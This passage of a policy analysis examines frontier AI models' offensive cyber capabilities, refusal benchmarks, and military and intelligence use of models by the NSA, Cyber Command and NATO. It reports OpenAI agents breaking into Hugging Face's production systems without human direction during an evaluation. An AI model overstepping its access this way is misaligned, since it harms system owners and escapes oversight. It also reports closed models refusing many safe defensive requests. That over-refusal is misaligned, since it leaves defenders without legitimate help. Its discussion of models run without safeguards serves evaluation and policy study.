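Results from one model cannot prove this, though. Moonshot may have missed some of the material, and much of the material it had no reason to remove, such as explanations of how to repair flaws, also teaches how attacks work. The predecessor may have differed in size, data and training method, so the 48 points do not measure general ability alone. Scores near the top of a scale can also understate a loss, and a different test might have shown a larger one. If the score is the share of tasks solved, removing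 the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, and the additional failures could be on the hardest and most dangerous tasks.

Even if special training explains more of the progress than Anthropic says, a state did not necessarily ask for it, since banks and software companies also pay for security work. Showing that a partnership steered the research would require evidence of who requested the training, which test scores cannot provide.

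### The AI Security Institute's test networks

The most demanding public tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In its simpler tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

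These challenges test skills one at a time, while a real intrusion combines many steps across several computers. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model starts with a foothold and must reach a goal. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's weakly defended network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in its first evaluation, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Another range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems, which Stuxnet also attacked.

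ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI's results for a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder AISI range.

| Test network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first evaluation | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
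| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first evaluation | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 12; a technical fault stopped the other |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers did not plant an attack route, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

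Thesis9 also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If the older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failure suggests that the error did not make the network easy to attack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the control model, which the testers included for comparison.

Both Astra models ran without their cyber safeguards, so AISI warns that the results do not represent how the models behave in public use. The version without safeguards is probably more relevant for a state that obtains a model with fewer refusals.

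The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised AISI on its harder ranges, argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

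### Test scores and defended targets

A real network with good security has people who can notice strange activity, cut off a compromised computer and change passwords during an attack. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no such defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Zero Energy had higher technical barriers but still no security team. An intelligence agency may want to stay hidden in a foreign ministry's network for months, and these tests do not measure the stealth that would require.

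Models are also less successful in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for models, so its failure on the elite ones may not last long.

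During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026, *CyberDualEval*). The episode shows that models can get into systems that were not built as tests. However, a single break-in is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed, or of whether they would work against a military network.

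Reports on real attacks are mixed. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 3 that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, with more than a thousand fixes to the Linux kernel in a single month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC announced a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were mostly using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, together with software that security testers had designed.

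Ordinary attackers seem to use AI to exploit old weaknesses faster, because many organisations have not fixed them. A state attacking a well-maintained network would have more use for the zero-day skills that Anthropic and Irregular tested. A successful operation of this kind would not appear in the NCSC's figures.

### CyberDualEval and the effect of refusals

CyberDualEval, a benchmark that Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026, measures both a model's skill and its refusals, since a skilled model is of little use to an attacker if it refuses to help. Its 430 tasks come from public collections of software flaws and hacking exercises, and each has three stages. The model must explain a flaw in a program, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit. It starts each stage afresh, so it can still attempt the next stage after refusing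 one.

The researchers counted all requests for explanations as safe and all requests for exploits as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts rated them from 1 to 4 by how much of an attacker's work each would complete. A proof of concept that only reached the faulty code got a 1, and one that achieved or nearly achieved the break-in got a 4. The researchers counted those rated 3 or 4 as risky.

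To check the ratings, the researchers gave two models finished proofs of concept and asked for exploits. With proofs rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without a proof. With proofs rated 3, its successes rose only from 14 to 17 of 24. Neither model produced an exploit from any of the 12 proofs rated 1. The ratings therefore reflect how much a proof helps an attacker.

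Saebo and colleagues tested ten models, including seven closed ones, whose makers do not publish the parameters. Five of the closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. The other two complied with some risky requests and were poor at distinguishing them from safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused. When the researchers could check the answers, these three succeeded on 62 to 68 percent of safe requests and 59 to 64 percent of risky ones.

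Excessive refusals hinder defenders. While Hugging Face was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. Defenders of a military network could face the same problem, which gives the Pentagon a legitimate reason to ask for fewer refusals.

The security flaws in the benchmark were already public, so models may have seen some of the solutions in training. The researchers could check success for only 86 of the 430 exploit stages. Pairs of experts agreed 82.4 percent of the time on whether a request was safe or risky, but gave the same danger rating only 52.5 percent of the time. A laboratory that trains a model to recognise risky requests has to make similarly uncertain judgements.

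CyberDualEval cannot measure how well a closed model would have done on tasks it refused. The AISI results partly fill that gap because they show what two of OpenAI's models can do without safeguards. Together, the tests suggest that refusals now limit the leading closed models more than lack of skill does. A state that wanted an offensive tool would therefore gain more from removing refusals than from paying for new research, which is why the disputed "minimal refusal rates" wording in the Pentagon's text for OpenAI would matter.

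Laboratories have been making the public versions of their models more restrictive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework, and OpenAI delayed public access because of it. As models become more capable, the difference between the public version and a version with fewer refusals matters more, as does who can get the latter.

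### The lead of closed models over open ones

Open-weight models are available to everyone, so the time they take to match closed models is a rough measure of how long privileged access to a closed model gives a state capabilities that others cannot get.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI found a gap of six to ten months in 2025 and a narrower one in tests of models up to early 2026. AISI cautioned that its later result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The gap may have widened again after those releases, or the two organisations may have measured it differently.

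Half a year is a substantial lead at the current pace. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model six to seven months ahead could handle tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so the advantage may be larger.

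But a state keeps this lead only if it keeps getting new models. If a government obtained one closed model and then lost access, criminals and rival states could download something similar about seven months later. States therefore have a reason to prefer continuing partnerships, with early access to each new model, over a single purchase. The short lead also limits what a laboratory can achieve by refusing a state's terms. A military that lost its closed models could use open ones and be roughly half a year behind, or not behind at all if a competing laboratory accepted its terms.

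A state can keep benefiting from its lead after the lead ends. A zero-day that an agency finds with a closed model remains useful until someone else finds and repairs it, and the NSA kept EternalBlue secret for more than five years. Keeping a flaw secret that long is probably becoming harder, since the large number of repairs in 2026 suggests that software makers are finding many of the same flaws with similar models. The advantage may last longer for flaws that are hard to repair, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

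Moonshot's filtering slightly complicates the estimate. An open-weight laboratory that limits its model's hacking skill widens the measured gap, but a state could use the published parameters to train the model on the missing material. For a capable government, the gap could therefore be smaller than benchmarks show.

### "The LLM Mirage" and tests of weapons uses

In *The LLM Mirage* (January 2026), Gupta and Reddie think that policymakers pay too much attention to large language models. They criticise the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. American policy has often relied on that assumption. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and export controls restrict the most powerful chips. Gupta and Reddie argue that such rules leave out small, specialised systems that an adversary can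 build with the right data and ordinary hardware.

Their best examples come from physical warfare. Ukraine's armed forces run models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models have, on computers about 14 times less powerful than a leading AI chip. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun contains images for training a system to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither example requires a general-purpose model or a partnership with the laboratory that makes one.

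Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by what a system can do or what someone intends to do with it, rather than by thresholds for computing power. They want regularly updated tests of specific harmful uses that consider a system's data and algorithms as well as its computing power. This would make claims easier to check, because one can measure whether a system recognises a destroyer's radar in bad weather on a cheap computer, while a general claim that a model is dangerous is hard to prove or disprove.

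The argument is less convincing for cyberattacks. Three months after the paper, a large general-purpose model proved far better than its predecessors at writing exploits. Small models may still be enough for part of the work. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Under Gupta and Reddie's definition, a system that can generate zero-day exploits counts as a weaponised capability whatever its developer intended. Mythos Preview would qualify, but so would a tool that a software company uses to test and repair its own products. The definition needs something like CyberDualEval's ratings to separate the two.

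They are still right to demand specific tests, because a model's cyber scores are a poor guide to its usefulness in other weapons. A model that codes well might help an engineer write software for a missile, but that does not show that it can guide one, identify a target in drone footage or judge whether a strike would kill civilians. A weapon may also have to work without a connection to a data centre, which favours the small systems that Gupta and Reddie describe. The largest laboratories' models are more likely to contribute through planning and intelligence analysis, which the cyber tests do not measure.

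## Reported military and intelligence use

Officials and companies have spoken openly about using general-purpose models for defence, training and planning offensive work. Claims that these models have already contributed to real intrusions or air strikes rest mainly on anonymous sources.

### The National Security Agency and Mythos

In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* became the first report that the agency was using the model. It cited two anonymous sources, one of whom said Mythos was being used more widely within the Pentagon. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's products threatened national security. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos, though most other organisations with access were using it to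 search their own systems for flaws.

In early June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) cites two people familiar with the arrangement as saying that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware reported that the engineers were also customising the model for "specialized applications". Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed any of this when WinBuzzer published *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

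Many outlets repeated the story, some in stronger terms than the evidence supports. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the operations as under way, but states only that Mythos "could be used" to break into Chinese or Iranian networks. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) treats the model's use in offensive missions as unconfirmed. These articles all summarise one newspaper's reporting, so their number does not make it more reliable. The earlier Axios sources support the claim that the NSA had Mythos, but not the claim that it used Mythos to attack anyone.

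The story is still plausible. Anthropic's usage policy for its Pentagon work already permitted offensive cyber operations, so the engineers would not have been breaking the company's rules. The NSA also seems to have moved towards offence gradually. Curry (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft systems for vulnerabilities, and only then began to explore offensive uses. Testing Microsoft systems could serve either defence or offence.

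Later in June, the administration cut off part of the NSA's access by imposing export controls on Anthropic. The controls, for which it cited national security, forced the company to pull back its most advanced models, including Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* relies on two anonymous sources. One said some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose Mythos. The other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

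An unnamed US official told The Economist's defence editor, who posted the account online, that the NSA's red teams, its security testers, had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The restriction therefore seems to have affected defensive work. Offensive operators may have had a separate arrangement, and it is unclear whether they lost any access.

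Senator Mark Warner said on the record that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The same official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd's account of the red-team test. Warner's account was easy to get wrong because he was repeating a conversation about secret work.

### Cyber Command's AI programme

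Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the first chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, has given the most direct official account of offensive plans. In spring 2026 he told Axios how the command intends to use AI in both attack and defence (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*).

Axios reports that 2026 is the first year Cyber Command has had money specifically for AI. The command is spending it on trials of commercial models and on infrastructure that lets its operators switch between them. If Axios means the government's fiscal year, which began in October 2025, that period includes the command's $3.5 million award to OpenAI for "AI platform training".

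Novotny wants operators to be able to choose any model, even "an open-source made-in-China model". This makes it harder for a laboratory to influence the command by refusing its terms, because the command is preparing to replace any supplier. The programme is also unlikely to steer a laboratory's research, because a buyer that designs its systems around whatever the market offers has less need to ask for something special.

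One of Novotny's remarks, however, suggests customisation. "If we train a model to go hack an entire country," he said, the command would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools there. He was responding hypothetically to a concern about harm to civilians, so the remark is not evidence that such a model exists. The command could also train an open-weight model for this purpose without involving the laboratory that made it.

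Novotny said existing military rules, rather than new ones for AI, would govern the risk of hitting civilian systems. He also told a panel that the military's purpose, "at some scope and scale", was to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". The command is testing different degrees of human oversight and, he said, "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". That could mean anything from an operator approving every command that a model sends to a foreign computer to an operator approving a goal and then watching for problems. Approving every command gives much better control, but it would sacrifice most of the speed that makes AI attractive for these operations. Novotny has not said publicly where in that range the command would operate.

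### OpenAI's models at NATO

NATO's use of OpenAI's cyber models is publicly documented, although most of the details come from OpenAI, which sells the models. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which OpenAI published on November 17, 2026, describes access for NATO's core institutions through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency. OpenAI provides the models through Daybreak, its programme for authorised security work. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month.

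That figure shows heavy use, but it is weak evidence of what NATO achieved, because an agent that rereads a long program at each step of a task uses tokens every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify which period the figure covers.

The published results come from other European bodies and are about fixing software flaws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and fixes for all four are available. ENISA and a second EU team also checked 27 software projects with models from several companies. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them. In Poland, the national response team used OpenAI's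 models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers. MikroTik's fixes blocked the attacks the team had already seen, so attackers had been using at least some of these flaws.

The Crossed Swords exercise in November is harder to describe as defence. OpenAI helped with a new part of the exercise in which participants used Daybreak to build and deploy AI agents for "cyber operations", with an emphasis on human oversight. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for the alliance's future capabilities, says Crossed Swords focuses on offensive cyber operations combined with "kinetic" ones, meaning physical attacks. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) also presents the use of Daybreak as part of offensive training. *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners*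 (Hoover), the US Air National Guard's account of the 2025 exercise, mentions both offensive and defensive skills.

A programme that OpenAI presents as help for "trusted defenders" has therefore also helped NATO personnel practise attacks. OpenAI's products allow for this. The trade publication Pipeline describes two versions, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more closely controlled tasks such as penetration testing, in which hired testers break into a system with its owner's permission. An exercise on a practice network harms nobody, and knowing how intruders work helps people stop them, but the agents and skills that participants took home could also be useful in a real operation.

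NATO does not appear to depend on OpenAI. Dylan Browne, who runs its Communications and Information Agency, wants to use the experience to "evaluate competing solutions" and control costs. A customer still comparing suppliers is unlikely to have much influence over one supplier's research.

### The US programme for private cyber operations

The US government is also preparing to let private companies attack foreign cybercriminals. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (December 2025), the first report of the idea, relied on anonymous sources. It reported that the White House wanted businesses to help mount cyberattacks on foreign adversaries, and that a draft strategy covered both criminal and state-sponsored hackers.

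National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross denied this after the strategy came out in 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn't pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*, he said companies would tell the government about the threats they faced but would not carry out offensive operations themselves. On August 12, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the departments of Justice and Homeland Security to set up a programme for such operations. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, explain that vetted US companies will be able to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal organisations. Cairncross may have described the policy accurately at the time, but the anonymous sources were closer to what happened. They were not completely right, because the memorandum covers criminal groups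 and not hackers who work for states.

The programme is a large legal change. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* explains that US law had firmly prohibited private companies from breaking into attackers' computers or planting malware on them in retaliation. The memorandum lets companies do this under contract with federal agencies. The government had until October 11 to write operating procedures, including minimum standards for technical skill, staff vetting and building security, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. Four days after that deadline, officials were still preparing the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*.

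Companies have reasons to hesitate. IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026) warns that criminals and governments might retaliate against participants. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* says that some states coordinate with cybercriminals, so an operation against a gang could prompt more attacks by the state behind it, including on companies that took no part.

*Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* describes a programme for cybersecurity companies, which will work under government approval and oversight. AI laboratories may never join the programme, but they could supply the companies that do. A contractor licensed to disrupt a ransomware gang would want a model that writes exploits without refusing, and the laboratory would have to decide whether government approval was enough to justify providing one. If the programme grows, private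 companies could add to the state's demand for offensive AI.

### The Iran war and the Venezuela raid

Reports of AI in air strikes raise a different problem, because the model's contribution can range from trivial to decisive. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's models had helped with "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. Curry mentions a report from the same month that the Pentagon used Claude before and during the war. The Pentagon was then still within the six months President Trump had given it to phase out Anthropic's products.

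Target identification could mean several things. An analyst might ask Claude which of a thousand intelligence reports mention a missile store, then check each one. Or the analyst might ask for a ranked list of buildings to bomb and pass it on with little checking. Neither use would necessarily break Anthropic's rule against fully autonomous weapons, provided a person made the final decision. The published descriptions don't distinguish between these cases, so the public can't tell how far a commander relied on the model, which matters more for civilians' safety than whether the model was used.

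Press reports based on anonymous sources also linked Claude to the US raid in Venezuela in January 2026. These reports are weaker evidence than those on Iran because they do not establish what the model did.

Anthropic may not know much about how the military uses its models, because it cannot see the military's prompts. It can describe its rules but cannot confirm that a particular strike followed them. OpenAI may see more of the military's use because it runs its models in its own cloud.

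Nothing in these reports suggests that Anthropic built Claude to choose targets. A model that summarises long documents for lawyers can do the same for military analysts. If the reports are accurate, they show a state using an ordinary or lightly adapted model in war, but they are not evidence that military needs changed what Anthropic researched.

### What embedding changes

OpenAI's sales to the US government in April 2026 offer a useful comparison with the NSA arrangement. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (Axios, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes this as a system where access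 grows "with trust, validation, and safeguards". Once an agency passes the vetting, its staff have to make the product work for their own tasks.

An engineer embedded in an agency can build tools that help it use a model. In a hypothetical case, a model keeps failing to analyze the software in an old type of router because the router uses an unusual processor. A customer who had only bought access might give up or complain. An embedded engineer could write a tool that translates the processor's instructions into a form the model handles well. The agency would keep the tool, which need not affect anyone else.

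The engineer could also tell the laboratory's researchers that the model was weak on such processors. If the researchers then added practice problems on them to its training, every later customer would get a model that understood old routers better. Secrecy rules might forbid the engineer from saying even this, but they would be hard to enforce against a remark as vague as "it should be better at old hardware".

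OpenAI will get feedback without embedding from the banks and technology companies that use its cyber models. SecurityBrief UK writes that OpenAI expects to use this feedback in its safety systems and in deciding how to release defensive tools. A bank's complaints will concern protecting its own network, while an NSA operator's may concern getting into someone else's.

Engineers on site may notice misuse, but they depend on the agency for their security clearances and may come to share its aims after months of working on its problems. OpenAI's contract for classified work also allows the company to post engineers to combatant commands.

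### The legal status of engineers in hostilities

An engineer who helps military hackers during a war may lose some of a civilian's legal protection. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflicts, forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, explain how the International Committee of the Red Cross interpreted this rule in 2009. Under its guidance, an act is direct participation only if it meets three conditions:

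1. It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people or property.
2. It causes that harm directly.
3. Its specific purpose is to cause the harm in support of one side or to the detriment of another.

The condition that an act cause harm directly matters most for laboratory staff. An act can meet it by causing the harm in one step or by being "an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that causes the harm. In a drone strike, for example, the person who marks the target and the radio operator who passes on the order both participate directly, even though someone else fires the missile. Research, weapons production and the training of personnel normally do not count as direct participation, even if the attack would have been impossible without them.

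By this test, a researcher who trains Mythos at Anthropic's offices remains an ordinary civilian. An engineer who teaches NSA staff to use it most likely does too. An engineer who adapted the model so that operators could disable a particular Iranian air-defence network before a raid would probably be participating directly. The engineers' legal status therefore depends on whether they help with live operations, which is unclear from the Financial Times report.

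These rules apply only in an armed conflict. Stealing files from a Chinese ministry in peacetime may break Chinese law, but it is not participation in hostilities. In a war, an engineer who participated directly would be a lawful target for as long as the participation lasted. As a civilian, the engineer would also lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for fighting. For someone who works in an office in Maryland, being arrested on a later trip abroad may be a more realistic danger than being attacked. The Red Cross guidance is not a treaty, and governments may define direct participation differently.

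Saito and colleagues argue that autonomous AI makes the test harder to apply. They imagine a volunteer hacker who gives a group of AI agents a broad goal and lets them choose the methods. The agents make the decisions that lead to harm after the volunteer has stopped acting. Because the harm doesn't follow in one step and the volunteer isn't part of a joint operation with other people, the guidance would treat launching the attack much like scientific research. Saito and colleagues think this defeats the rule's purpose. They suggest that the law needs a measure of how much the person decided when setting up the system, which existing tools for governing AI do not record.

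The example of lone volunteers fits the NSA less well. An NSA engineer works beside officers who choose the target and start the operation, so a lawyer can still ask whether the engineer's work was part of it. That question becomes harder to answer if officers start giving agents broad goals, as the volunteers do. An engineer who set the limits on what the agents could do might then have decided more about the attack than the officer who launched it.

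### The case for offensive use and the objections

The reported reason for the NSA arrangement is that America's adversaries will use similar models, so the United States should gain an advantage early. Some evidence supports the prediction about adversaries. According to Saito and colleagues, Microsoft found in 2024 that a Russian military intelligence unit had used language models to research satellite communications and radar technology and to help with programming. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* that AI played a part in recent break-ins to American and Canadian systems.

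OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber skills are unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long. This is a good reason to hurry with defence but a weaker one to build offensive tools, because the advantage may be short, even if some flaws found in the meantime stay useful. The same reasoning can also justify the same preparations in China or Russia, and each side can then cite the other's preparations to support its own argument.

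Supporters of offensive operations also argue that defence alone is not enough. Lori Reynolds, a retired general who once led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, told a conference that the United States should "constantly be sparring as far away from our territory as we can". An agency inside an enemy's network may see an attack while the enemy is still preparing it. Defenders also need to know how attacks work, and the NSA's red teams showed this when they used Mythos to find flaws in classified systems. But the red teams needed permission to attack only their own side's systems, so their success doesn't show that the NSA has to break into foreign networks with the same model.

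Early access to Mythos did not closely follow defensive needs. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the NSA had the model but CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, did not. This may have resulted from disorganisation more than a preference for attack. The administration had spent a year cutting CISA's capacity, and Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do.

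The most serious commercial objection concerns trust. By June, Project Glasswing had expanded to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to WinBuzzer. Those organisations use Anthropic's model to look for weak points in their own software. At the same time, if the Financial Times is right, Anthropic's engineers were helping a spy agency exploit weak points abroad. There is no report that information passed between the two programmes, but a European bank might still ask how Anthropic keeps them apart, and an answer that depends on classified arrangements would be hard to check. Anthropic's foreign customers give it a reason to limit its work for the NSA, or at least to avoid publicising it.

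### Evidence of feedback into civilian research

No public evidence shows that military or intelligence operations have changed what a laboratory's civilian researchers work on. The Financial Times report describes Anthropic helping the NSA, not the reverse. Anthropic has used feedback from national security agencies to build Claude Gov, but that is a separate set of models for government customers. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts allow briefings meant to inform what laboratories develop, but it is not known whether any briefing did so.

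Better cyber skills in the next public model would not be enough to show such feedback, because ordinary progress in programming produces them anyway. More specific evidence would be needed, such as:

- an internal document or a named employee's account of a research team that added training tasks because an operation had exposed a weakness
- a sudden improvement in a skill with little civilian value, soon after a laboratory began to work with an agency that needed it
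- records of embedded engineers who moved back to teams that train general-purpose models, together with a change in those teams' priorities
- government test problems, or imitations of them, among the tests that a laboratory uses to choose between versions of its public model

Outsiders would most easily notice a skill with little civilian value, but there may be few such skills in cyber operations. Staying hidden in a network for months is one candidate, but a security company could want a model that does this to test its customers' defences. Skill at handling a particular country's military equipment would be a stronger sign of military use, since hardly any civilian customer would pay for it.

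The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The NSA arrangement became public in June 2026, and a change in research priorities could take longer than six months to appear in a released model. Most people who would know about such a change have signed secrecy agreements. The group is small, though, at about six engineers, and their reported task was to adapt a model that Anthropic had already built. Laboratories could help outside researchers learn more, without revealing any operation, by publishing how many staff they embed with governments and whether those staff later return to general research.

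## How governments learn of weaknesses that laboratories find

A laboratory can pass offensive knowledge to the state by reporting a flaw, even if none of its engineers go to work there. Suppose researchers test an unreleased model on a popular email program, and the model finds a way for strangers to read other people's messages. The researchers want the flaw fixed, so they tell their government. The government could alert the program's maker, or it could say nothing and read foreign officials' mail. It could also quietly move its own ministries to another program, read foreign officials' mail for a year, and then alert the maker. The researchers' work is equally defensive in all three cases.

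Laboratories can avoid most of this problem by telling the maker about a flaw first. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first. But the mathematics of encryption has no single maintainer, and Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in it in autumn 2026.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

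The US government decides whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the competing interests of its agencies. The process dates from 2010, and the White House published a charter for it in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack. The process is presidential policy rather than law, so a president can change it without Congress.

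The charter gives seats on a review board to the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Department of Defense. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat, which receives the reports and keeps the records. A case goes through these steps:

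1. An agency that discovers a new flaw, unknown to the public, reports it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day. They have five business days to agree or to declare an interest.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to find a solution. Failing that, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
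4. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, and whether users would install a repair. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and whether the government could get the same result another way. It also considers how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had kept the flaw secret, and how likely someone else is to find it. AI should push the board towards disclosure on this last factor, because if one laboratory's model can find a flaw, a competitor's model can probably find it a few months later.

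The exceptions could be large. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict what the government may reveal, and some sensitive operations also fall outside the normal procedure. The agency concerned keeps its own list of the exempted flaws and reports them to the board's chair. The annex that defines the exceptions is classified.

Little information is public. In early 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a one-page report that showed agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of these had first entered the process in earlier years, so the government had kept some of them for a time before disclosing them. The report didn't include the number of flaws that the government still kept. If the 91 percent disclosure rate that the NSA's former director cited still held, that number would be about four. But that rate is about a decade old, and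 outsiders can't check it.

The charter does not mention AI companies, so how it applies to their reports depends on whom they have told. Under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it, so the board has nothing to decide if a laboratory has already told the maker. If the laboratory tells only the government, the agency that receives the report would be expected to submit it, unless a secrecy agreement with the laboratory brings it under the exception for private partners. Government staff who use a laboratory's model to find a flaw themselves should submit it like any other discovery. No public record shows how agencies have handled any such case.

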